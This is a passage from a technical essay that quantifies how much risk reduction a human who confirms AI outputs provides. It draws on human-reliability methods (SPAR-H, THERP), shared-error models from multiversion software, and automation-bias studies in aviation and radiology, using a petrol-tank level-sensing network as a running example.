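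The claim covers the whole function, including the sensor, alarm display, operator and valve. If the sensor and valve each have a PFD of 0.02 and the operator fails on 10 per cent of demands, the function fails on about 14 per cent of demands, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 7. To claim a risk reduction factor above 10 with the same equipment, the owner would have to show that the operator fails on less than about 6 per cent of demands.

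HSE leaves the question of how reliable an operator is to human reliability assessment, which it warns requires expertise to apply and is subject to user error.

### What the human-reliability methods estimate

*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists three widely used methods: THERP (1983), HEART (1986) and SPAR-H (2005). All three start with a base error rate for a type of task and adjust it for the conditions. With HEART, the analyst matches the task to one of several generic types, then multiplies that type's error rate by a factor for each condition that makes mistakes more likely, such as time pressure.

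SPAR-H starts with an error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, so under ordinary conditions the two together fail about 11 times in 1,000, a risk reduction factor of roughly 90. The analyst then applies multipliers for the actual conditions. If there is barely enough time for the diagnosis, the multiplier is 10, which raises the diagnosis error rate to 0.1 and lowers the risk reduction factor to about 10, the value used by convention. Using the conventional value therefore amounts to assuming that operators will be working under pressure, which seems sensible for an emergency.

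Another SPAR-H multiplier, for missing or misleading displays, matters more for AI. It raises the error rate for diagnosis by a factor of 50, from 0.01 to 0.5. A screen that shows 82 per cent for a nearly full tank is arguably misleading, in which case SPAR-H would give the operator a risk reduction factor of only about 2. The multiplier was a judgement about control rooms, so applying it to neural networks gives a rough indication at best.

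THERP's figures for carrying out an action are in a similar range. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the draft of the THERP handbook, Swain and Guttmann (1980) put the chance of leaving out a step at 0.001 when a person follows a short procedure and correctly ticks off each item, and at 0.01 for a long procedure without ticks. An operator who knows that a valve needs closing is therefore unlikely to leave it open.

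Bridges and colleagues adapt SPAR-H to chemical plants and adjust the error rate for how often operators practise. Their lowest error rate is 0.0008, for a response practised about 250 times a year. Their formula multiplies this by about 27 for a response practised once a year, giving roughly 0.022. High stress and slight fatigue each double the rate, so the response of an operator with both has a PFD of about 0.088, just low enough to be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10.

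Poor procedures would remove that credit. The consultants say that procedures in the process industry are normally at most 75 per cent accurate, and the multiplier for such procedures is 20. Even a calm and rested operator would then have a PFD of about 0.44. By this method, many plants that claim a factor of 10 for a human response are probably not entitled to it.

### How often a checker misses someone else's error

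A person who confirms an AI output is checking the AI's work, whereas an operator who answers an alarm is performing the task themselves. Swain and Guttmann estimate error rates for checking separately. Their figures are the chance that a checker misses an error when there is one, so they are the closest equivalent in these methods to the conditional miss rate.

| Type of check | Chance of missing an error | Risk reduction factor |
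|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 | 10 |
| Routine check without written material | 0.20 | 5 |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 | 20 |
| Hands-on check that involves taking measurements | 0.01 | 100 |
| Second person to check the same routine work | 0.5 | 2 |
| Partner who reads out the instructions and also checks | 0.5 | 2 |

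The probability that a routine check misses an error is very uncertain. It ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 with a checklist and from 0.10 to 0.90 without written material. In the worst case, a check without written material stops only one error in ten. Swain and Guttmann recommend giving no credit for a third checker.

Confirming an AI output usually resembles the routine checks. A tank operator who looks at the network's reading and clicks "confirm" many times a shift has no special reason to be alert. An operator who measures the level with a dipstick before each confirmation is closer to the hands-on check, and the risk reduction factor could approach 100. But most of that reduction would come from the dipstick reading, so the owner might reasonably question whether the network is needed.

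All the figures apply only if the checker carries out the check and can see the error directly, without interpretation. A valve that is visibly open when it should be closed meets the second condition, but a plausible level reading on a screen or a shadow on a CT scan that might be a bleed does not. The miss rate is presumably higher when the checker has to interpret what they see.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the second assumption with an example from an assembly plant. An inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt independently, then watch the meter on the wrench as the assembler tightened it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be, and the assembler watched the inspector's face rather than the meter until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst would usually credit such a check with catching nine errors in ten. Because there was no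 second check, an analyst who did so here would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of 10.

Even occasional lapses substantially weaken the check. If operators check properly half the time and click "confirm" without checking the rest of the time, a miss rate of 0.10 becomes 0.55, and the risk reduction factor falls from 10 to less than 2.

The handbook's treatment of supervisors suggests that people are more likely to neglect checking when the work is usually right. Operators fail to carry out a single spoken instruction about once in 1,000 times, so supervisors seldom check whether they did it. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a supervisor who has told an operator to reopen a valve will wrongly believe it is open in 90 per cent of the cases where it is not, and they give the supervisor no credit for catching the error. Users of an accurate AI system could become similarly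 unlikely to check its work, though they have a formal duty to look at each output.

### How weak the data are

Swain and Guttmann say they had "no objective data" on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated their checker figures from studies of industrial inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. They took the central figure of 0.10 from an earlier reactor safety study, WASH-1400, and found no data that justified changing it. They doubled it for checks without written material and halved it for one-off checks.

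The inspectors in those studies found between 30 and 90 per cent of the defects, so their miss rates ran from 0.1 to 0.7. The handbook's main estimate matches the lowest of these rates. Swain and Guttmann defend it by arguing that checkers in nuclear plants are less passive than assembly-line inspectors and usually know exactly what they are looking for. This argument is reasonable for valves but applies poorly to AI. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare (1 per cent or less), when they only looked on, and when each item could have several kinds of defect. A person who confirms the outputs of a fairly accurate AI system may well face all three conditions.

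Repeated inspections can still miss many defects. In one experiment, experienced electronics inspectors found 45 per cent of the defects on the first inspection and about 15 per cent more on each of the next two, leaving about a quarter undetected. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so routine work might produce worse results.

HSE (2009) funded a project to form a view on which human-reliability tools are acceptable in risk assessments. NRC staff have compiled newer data on human error to support a method called IDHEAS-ECA, and plan to add more as they become available. But for a human check on AI, any generic figure is only a starting point until somebody has measured the miss rate on the actual task.

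### Screening a person who confirms an AI output

Bridges and colleagues give four screening questions for deciding whether a site can assume a PFD of 0.1 on expert judgement alone. If any answer is yes, the site must calculate the PFD or collect its own data. The answers below compare an operator who responds to a separate high-level alarm on the tank with one who confirms the network's readings.

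| Screening question | Answering the alarm | Confirming the network's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the operator have less than 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and act? | No, there are 20 minutes | Often yes, because nothing marks the start of the problem |
| Must the operator respond without explicit criteria and instructions? | No, the instruction is to close the valve | Usually yes |
| Does the response involve several people? | No | Usually no |
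| Does the response give no feedback that it has worked? | No, the separate gauge stops rising | Yes, if the network is the only gauge |

The questions have less authority than the criteria for an independent protection layer. According to Bridges and colleagues, the draft of the 2015 CCPS guidelines included much of their material on validation, but the final book left it out. The questions are still sensible, and crediting a check that fails them with a factor of 10 would require very good evidence.

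The third question usually causes the least difficulty, since one person can confirm or reject most outputs. It can be a problem in a hospital if an emergency doctor has to call a radiologist before overruling the AI. The answer to the first question depends on how much time the process allows. A tank that takes hours to fill leaves time for a second look, but a pilot may have only a few minutes to accept or reject a recommended diversion.

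A human check most often fails the second question. "Reject the reading if it looks wrong" is not an explicit criterion, because it doesn't define a wrong reading. A better instruction would be: "Before confirming, read the float gauge. If it differs from the network's reading by more than 3 percentage points, stop the pump." The float gauge also shows whether stopping the pump has worked.

But a simple circuit could make the same comparison and stop the pump automatically, so the owner has least need of a human in the cases where a human check is easiest to credit. More typically, a person is used because engineers cannot write down what counts as a correct output, so the operator has to recognise errors that nobody has described in advance. This looks very much like diagnosing a novel fault, for which Bridges and colleagues allow no credit in LOPA.

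That conclusion may be too harsh for familiar errors. If the site knows that foam makes the network give wrong readings, it can train operators to look for foam in the camera picture and to use the float gauge whenever they see it. The owner could then argue for some credit against that error. That credit would not cover a wrong reading caused by a new lamp above the tank, which nobody has told the operators to expect.

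### Why credit for answering alarms does not carry over

An operator who is credited with a risk reduction factor of 10 for answering an alarm does not necessarily merit the same credit for checking an AI, because the operator finds out that something is wrong in a different way. This holds even if the person has the same training, works the same shift and closes the same valve.

A high-level alarm has its own sensor, independent of the network. It sounds when the operator needs to act, and a written procedure sets out the response. A wrong output from the network usually comes with no separate sensor, alarm or procedure, so the operator has to notice the error unprompted and then decide what to do.

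Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 alarm responses. Operators responded correctly and in time in every drill, with average times between about 2 and 7 minutes against limits of 10 to 30. However, a tester started each drill by handing the operator a card describing the alarm. The drills therefore measured whether operators knew what to do and could do it quickly, but not whether they would have noticed the alarm, as Bridges and colleagues point out. They also recommend doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, but this has no effect here because the observed rate was zero.

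Leaving detection out of a test matters more for a human check on AI than for an alarm. A working alarm is hard to miss in a quiet control room, whereas detecting the error is most of the task in checking an AI. If operators were told at the start of a drill that the network's reading was wrong, the drill would confirm that they can close a valve, which there was little doubt about, but not that they can notice the error themselves.

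A cautious assessor would therefore start from the checker figures instead of the alarm convention. For a routine check, these give a risk reduction factor of 5 to 10 if errors are plainly visible and people look for them. The SPAR-H multiplier for misleading displays suggests a factor of about 2 if the operator has little other information. An owner who needs a dependable factor of 10 could fit a high-level alarm with a sensor separate from both the network and the trip. The operator's response to that alarm could then qualify as an independent protection layer, but the credit would be for the alarm function, and the owner could not claim it again for the operator's confirmation of the network's readings.

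## How shared errors reduce the credit

The risk reduction factors of 5 to 10 for a routine check are based on how often checkers miss errors in general. An operator who confirms a neural network's readings has to catch the specific errors that this network makes, and whatever misled the network may also mislead the operator.

Suppose the owner of the petrol tank shows operators 1,000 camera pictures of dangerously full tanks, without the network's readings, and they fail to recognise 100 of them. Their unaided miss rate is 0.1, which suggests a risk reduction factor of 10. The network misjudges 40 of the same pictures, and the unaided operators miss 12 of those 40, or 30 per cent. Another group of operators then sees the 40 pictures with the network's wrong reading beside each one, and misses 24. Their conditional miss rate is 0.6, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 1.7.

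The check matters only on the pictures the network gets wrong, so its credit depends on the conditional miss rate. An owner who tests operators without the network, or takes a checker figure from a handbook, has only the unaided rate. Using that rate in this example would overstate the protection by a factor of six.

### Where dependence comes from

Dependence is the degree to which one party's failure makes the other's more likely. Some dependence arises because certain cases are hard for both parties. A very small bleed is faint on a CT scan, so a radiologist will tend to miss the same bleeds as the software even if they never interact.

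The person and the AI may also rely on the same data or sensor. If the operator and the network both use images from one camera, a fogged lens misleads both. Training data can also cause shared errors, though less visibly. If the operators who labelled the training pictures always mistook a wet streak on the wall for the petrol level, the network has learned to make the same mistake.

Finally, the person has usually read the AI's answer before judging, and may simply accept it. In the example with 1,000 pictures, hard cases and the shared camera raised the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.3, and reading the answer raised it to 0.6.

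These sources need different remedies. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) separates common cause failures, such as the fogged lens, from cascades, in which one failure brings about another. A second camera would deal with the fogged lens. If the network's answer causes the operator to miss an error, that is a cascade, and a second camera helps only if the operator looks at its image. Samanta and Mitra also point out that human cascades run in one direction. A technician who makes a mistake on one component may repeat it on the next, but a mistake on the last component can't affect the first. Likewise, the network's answer can mislead the operator, whose own mistakes come too late to change that answer.

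People can also hold on to a wrong belief despite evidence against it. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) lists, among the causes of dependent errors in nuclear plants, a mistaken idea of the plant's condition that leads the crew to dismiss data pointing to the correct response. A tank operator who has accepted a reading of 82 per cent might similarly explain away a delivery that is taking too long.

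### The joint failure rate

The effect of hard cases has a simple formula. Let a(x) be the chance that the network is dangerously wrong on transfer x, and h(x) the chance that the operator, judging alone, misses the danger. Assume for now that on any one transfer the two fail independently, so the chance that both fail is a(x) × h(x). Averaging over all transfers gives:

P(both fail) = average of a(x) × h(x) = (average of a) × (average of h) + covariance of a and h

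The covariance is positive if the network and the operator tend to struggle on the same transfers, and negative if they struggle on different ones. Some illustrative figures show how much it can matter:

| Camera picture | Share of transfers | Network wrong | Operator misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Foam | 10% | 0.091 | 0.55 | 0.05005 |
| All transfers | 100% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00505 |

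If the network and the operator missed independently, the probability that both miss would be the product of their average miss rates, 0.001. The covariance adds about 0.004, so they miss together about five times as often. When the network misses, the operator also misses about half the time (0.00505 divided by 0.01), so the operator's risk reduction factor is 2 instead of 10. All of this dependence comes from foam, and nobody in this example has seen the network's reading.

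If the operator read a float gauge instead of the camera picture, foam would not affect the check. The operator's miss rate would be 0.1 on every transfer, so it would not covary with the model's error rate, and the factor would return to 10. The covariance is zero as long as either party is equally reliable on all cases.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) develops this kind of model for programs that separate programmers write to the same specification. The difficulty of an input is the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. For two programs drawn at random from the same population, the covariance of their failures equals the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Keeping the programmers apart therefore does not make their programs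 fail independently.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, which can be prone to failure on different inputs. This version is a closer match for a person and a network. In their model, mixing methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case, even if the covariance is positive.

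Once an operator has read the network's answer, the two no longer fail independently on a given transfer. The calculation then has to replace h(x) with the chance that the operator misses the danger after seeing a wrong answer. If the operator accepts every answer, this chance is 1 on every transfer and the check doesn't reduce the risk.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently of one another. Engineers had proposed running several independently written programs side by side and taking a majority vote. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

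Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had run on several million cases in an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute.

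The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, there would have been about 126 cases of multiple failure.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This omission made one program fail 231 times, or about once in 4,300 cases, but that program failed in all 37 cases where the same omission made another program fail.

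Knight and Leveson caution that their result applies to one problem and may not extend to others. The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs. They conclude that voting may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless.

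A person and a neural network differ more in how they learn than two students do, so their errors may overlap less. But the tank operator sees the network's answers, while the students never saw each other's.

### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure dependence between a party that produces something and a party that checks it. The paper is about software security, where the product is code and the errors are exploitable flaws. Its coincident-failure ratio is:

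ρ = P(a flaw gets past both) ÷ [P(producer makes a flaw) × P(checker misses a flaw)]

The ratio's denominator is the checker's miss rate on flaws that testers plant independently of the producer. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, a higher ratio means they tend to fail together, and a lower one means they fail together less often than they would if they were independent. In the foam example, the ratio is about 5, and multiplying it by the unaided miss rate of 0.1 gives the conditional miss rate of 0.5. With that unaided rate, the ratio can't exceed 10, because at 10 the operator misses every error.

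Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of error, since a checker may be independent of the producer on some types but not on others. For the tank, this could mean one ratio for foam and another for poor light.

Planted errors can give a misleading ratio when the person has read the AI's answer. Suppose testers put false readings on the network's own screen, and an operator accepts whatever appears there. The check is worthless because the operator misses all the planted errors and all the network's own errors. Yet the ratio of the two miss rates is 1, which would normally suggest independence. If the operator misses 10% of errors when working unaided, dividing by that rate instead gives a ratio of 10. An assessor should therefore look at the conditional miss rate and not rely on the ratio alone.

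Ghanem expects people to be more independent of an AI than another AI would be, but treats this as something to measure for each pair. Ghanem also hypothesises that the ratio rises if reviewers see the AI's verdict before recording their own judgement. The evidence for this is indirect, and the paper reports no new experiment.

Using a second AI model as the checker does not remove the problem of shared errors. Ghanem describes two preprints from 2026 that tested programs written by AI models, and both found that the programs often failed together. One repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment. In the other, a majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

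### THERP's five levels of dependence

If nobody has measured the conditional miss rate, an analyst can estimate it with the dependence equations in THERP, the method from Swain and Guttmann's handbook. Here k is the unaided miss rate:

| Level of dependence | Conditional miss rate | Weight on certain failure | Highest possible risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0 | No limit |
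| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 5% | 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 14.3% | 7 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50% | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Each equation is a weighted average of k and 1. At high dependence, for example, the operator is certain to miss half of the network's errors and misses the others at the usual rate, k. Even an operator who never missed an error when working independently would then reduce the number of uncaught errors by a factor of only 2.

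The equations describe successive human actions, such as a technician setting one valve wrongly and then moving on to another, so applying them to a network and an operator is an analogy. Analysts choose the level of dependence based on how closely the actions are related in function, place and time. An operator who confirms a reading on the same screen a few seconds after it appears is close to the network in all these respects, which suggests at least high dependence. But the guidance was not written for machines, and another analyst could reasonably choose a different level.

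The weights are also doubtful. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which student operators raised the power of a simulated nuclear reactor from 2 to 50 per cent. They list eight pairs of actions, each with 12 to 16 trials. For each pair, they counted how often the later action failed when the earlier one had failed, then calculated the weight that would produce that rate. The weights ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's weight for moderate dependence.

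These estimates are preliminary and may well be too high. Six of the eight pairs had only one trial in which both actions failed, and one estimate of 100 per cent comes from a single student who failed both. Every listed pair had at least one double failure, and a pair with none would have scored zero. Yang and Park also assumed that k was 0.001, although the students failed the earlier actions in 6 to 33 per cent of trials. With k at 0.1, one estimate of 25 per cent would fall to about 17 per cent. The study provides better evidence that dependence varies a lot between tasks than it does for any particular weight.

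Herberger and Boring (2016) object in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that THERP's equations can give results that violate the laws of probability when the earlier failure is much more common than the later one. Suppose the first event happens 70 per cent of the time and the second 4 per cent. The second can then follow at most 5.7 per cent of the first events, even if it never happens without the first, yet complete dependence would put the figure at 100 per cent. This problem does not arise on the tank as long as the network's errors are rarer than the operator's misses.

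One alternative is IDHEAS-DEP, a newer NRC method. Analysts first decide whether two human failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For the cases in between, they can model how the earlier failure changes the conditions for the later one. This approach suits a wrong reading on a screen fairly well, because the reading is part of the operator's working conditions.

Another approach is to set a floor on the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence. Presley and colleagues quote guidance that this probability should not normally go below about 0.00001, since even a heart attack could defeat every action. That floor is far too low to affect a single check with a miss rate of 0.1 or more. Presley and colleagues object that a blanket minimum does not show how a plant could improve.

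### An example with 200 transfers a year

The following figures are illustrative. A model advises on 200 tank transfers a year and is dangerously wrong on 1 per cent of them, or 2 a year. The operator's unaided miss rate is 0.1, and the owner will tolerate 0.01 harmful events a year. The last column gives the risk reduction factor that the other barriers must supply:

| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | Operator's factor | Errors past the operator per year | Factor needed from other barriers |
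|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Low | 0.145 | 6.9 | 0.29 | 29 |
| Moderate | 0.229 | 4.4 | 0.46 | 46 |
| High | 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.10 | 110 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 200 |

An automatic trip with a factor of 20 would be in SIL 1 and one with a factor of 110 would be in SIL 2, so a judgement about dependence can change the integrity level of the equipment the owner has to buy. An owner who assumed independence and fitted a trip with a factor of exactly 20 would have 0.055 harmful events a year if dependence were high, more than five times the tolerable rate.

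The earlier trip, with its factor of 200, would just meet the target even if the operator caught nothing. But the trip must not share the network's camera or any other component whose failure could also cause the wrong advice.

Under high dependence, making the operator more skilled helps little. If training reduced the unaided miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the operator's factor would rise only from 1.8 to 2.0, compared with a rise from 10 to 100 under independence. The owner would do better to change the design so that the operator judges more independently.

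### A published calculation that assumes independence

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that evaluators should judge an AI together with the person who uses it. The paper responds to a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers considered current models unsafe, partly because the models identified less than 70 per cent of hazards. Radpour argues that an imperfect model can still catch hazards that a tired or distracted researcher misses. In Radpour's table, a researcher who misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI that misses 30 per cent have a joint failure rate of 6 per cent.

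If a researcher working alone misses 20 per cent of cases and the AI misses 30 per cent, their combined miss rate is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, only if the misses are independent. If the AI leaves the researcher's own performance unchanged, the combined rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, depending on how far the misses overlap. If the researcher relies entirely on the AI, the rate is 30 per cent, which is worse than the 20 per cent without the AI.

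With k at 0.2, THERP's equations give a joint miss rate of about 7 per cent at low dependence, 9 per cent at moderate and 18 per cent at high. The researcher alone misses 20 per cent of hazards, so high dependence would remove nearly all of the benefit. All these figures assume that the researcher acts on every hazard the AI raises.

Radpour describes uncritical deference to wrong AI output as the most dangerous case, but also claims that an advisory AI's errors remain largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention, and gives no measured correlation to support the 6 per cent. The paper cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. This is good evidence that such tools can help, but a benefit of that size is possible even with a fair amount of dependence between human and AI errors.

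Radpour's main point still holds: a model that misses 30 per cent of hazards may still make a laboratory safer. How much safer depends on how often the researcher also misses the hazards that the model misses, and someone has to measure that rate.

### When a pair does better than independence

In Littlewood and Miller's model, the covariance can also be negative. Suppose the tank operators know that foam confuses the network, so they check the float gauge carefully whenever they see it. They miss only 1 per cent of dangerous levels when there is foam, but 11 per cent when the picture is clear and they pay less attention. Their average miss rate is still 0.1, and the network's error rates are the same as in the earlier table. The conditional miss rate is about 0.019, which gives the operators a risk reduction factor of 53. With the same average miss rates for the network and the operators,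 the factor was 2 when foam confused both and 10 when foam made no difference to the operators.

People and AI systems seem to find different things hard. Ghanem cites research on small, deliberate changes to images that reliably fool classifiers but influence people only under severe time limits, and even then far less than they influence other classifiers. Radpour notes that a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency.

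An AI that never tires is equally reliable throughout a night shift, so by the covariance formula its errors are independent of human tiredness, but no better than that. To beat independence, the AI would have to be most reliable when the person is least reliable, or the person would have to be most careful where the AI is weakest. THERP can't be used to claim such an advantage because, as Herberger and Boring point out, it has no equations for negative dependence.

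The advantage also depends on the mix of cases. A new lamp above the tank might make the network misread clear pictures, which the operators check least carefully. The operators' factor could then fall from 53 to about 9, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

An owner who wanted credit for a 50-fold risk reduction would need to show that operators miss fewer than 2 per cent of the network's errors. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the operators would have to catch every one of about 150 errors. At two errors a year, normal operation would take 75 years to produce that many, so the evidence would have to come from trials with deliberately planted errors.

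## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice and missing what the AI omits

In the example with 1,000 camera pictures, operators who saw the network's wrong reading beside each picture missed twice as many dangerous levels as operators who judged the same pictures without it. Those figures were illustrative, but psychologists have measured the effect since the 1990s and call it automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots of highly automated aircraft, describe it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people rely on the output instead of looking for evidence and thinking about it.

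### How a wrong reading becomes the operator's own view

In the tank example, automation bias starts before the operator has formed any opinion. The operator reads "82 per cent full, continue filling" on the screen before looking at the camera picture. Someone who expects the surface at 82 per cent looks for it there, and may mistake a wet streak at that height for the surface of the petrol.

Once the operator has the reading, they also stop looking for other evidence. Checking the float gauge takes effort, and on most transfers it only confirms a number the operator already has. If contrary evidence turns up anyway, such as a delivery taking too long, the operator weighs it against a reading they have already half accepted.

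The right design depends on whether people fail to look or look and explain away what they see, because a second gauge helps only an operator who reads it and believes it.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong automated advice, as when the operator keeps filling because the screen recommends it. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the automation gave no warning, as when the operator misses petrol leaking from a flange because no alarm has sounded.

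The main risk in the confirmation arrangement is commission errors, because the person is prompted to accept each proposal. Omission errors can also occur if the system never proposes a necessary action. With an alarm-only system, the main risk is omission errors, although a false alarm can lead to a needless shutdown. People who judge first have already searched for themselves, so the AI's omissions do less harm, but wrong advice can still lead them to abandon a correct answer. The distinction is less clear in the override arrangement, because the person accepts a wrong action by doing nothing.

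### Experiments in simulated cockpits

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

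The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3 per cent). As a barrier against these events, the unaided students had a risk reduction factor of about 33, compared with about 2.5 for the aided students.

Commission errors were even more common. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six. The conditional miss rate was therefore 65 per cent, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 1.5.

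The participants were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake and a joystick task that needed constant attention, so the exact rates would not transfer to a control room. The comparison between the groups is more informative because both faced the same events on the same display and differed mainly in whether they had an aid.

Professional pilots also made both kinds of error when Mosier and colleagues tested them in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. According to Skitka, the bias persisted in a related simulator study of two-pilot crews.

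Skitka then tested whether people who follow wrong advice fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, each of which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. A similar study about a car's warning computer found an average of −0.01.

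Skitka concludes that commission errors in the simulator came mostly from not checking. This is plausible for gauges, which anyone can read once they look, but less convincing for images, which are open to interpretation. The medical studies below suggest that advice changes how people interpret an image they are looking at.

### Complacency, bias and attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), alongside work on complacency, the tendency to monitor automation less closely than one should. Researchers had mostly studied automation bias and complacency separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People then pay less attention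 to whatever the machine seems to be handling. This is sensible most of the time, but it leads them to miss the machine's failures.

On this account, skill should offer only limited protection, because the problem isn't laziness or ignorance. The review found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites the review when discussing engineers who approve AI-generated work, and points out that a record of human acceptance does not establish that the work is correct. Similarly, a log of a tank operator clicking "confirm" 200 times does not establish that those decisions were correct.

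### Radiologists and a wrong suggestion

The best-known recent measurement is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

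| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.2 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.8 |

The last column, calculated from the results, counts every wrong grade as a failure of the check. By that measure, even the very experienced radiologists stopped fewer than half of the errors. Experience mattered much more when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, where it made almost no difference.

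The study has several limitations. A wrong grade is not necessarily harmful, since some neighbouring grades lead to similar care. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than advice with no advice, so it does not show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misgraded by themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the researchers simulated the AI, so the results show how radiologists respond to supposed algorithmic advice rather than to a real product. The simulated system was also wrong on 30 per cent of the 40 images, a poor record for a clinical tool. This might have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a more accurate system, in which case the study understates the problem.

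### Smaller effects in newer studies

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, dealt with two of these limitations by using a commercial tool and having every radiologist read every scan with and without it. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), with at least four weeks between the two readings. On half the scans, the software marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

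Without the software, the inexperienced readers were certain that these places had no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With the false mark on the screen, that fell to 7. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, a change that could easily be due to chance, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Most of the changed ratings were for arteries that the same reader had confidently called normal without the software. These readers had examined the artery both times, so the mark seems to have altered their interpretation as well as their search.

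The software also helped inexperienced readers, who found 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But the study had only three readers in each experience group, and it tested false alarms, so it offers little evidence about what happens when the software misses an aneurysm.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, compared each person's accuracy before and after they saw the AI's output. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. Incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students. Participants had seen the image and given an answer before the AI could direct their attention, which probably explains part of the difference from the mammography study.

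A third study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the confirmation arrangement. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women, which included 95 breasts with cancer. Four other radiologists then reviewed the marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. One author works for the company that makes the AI.

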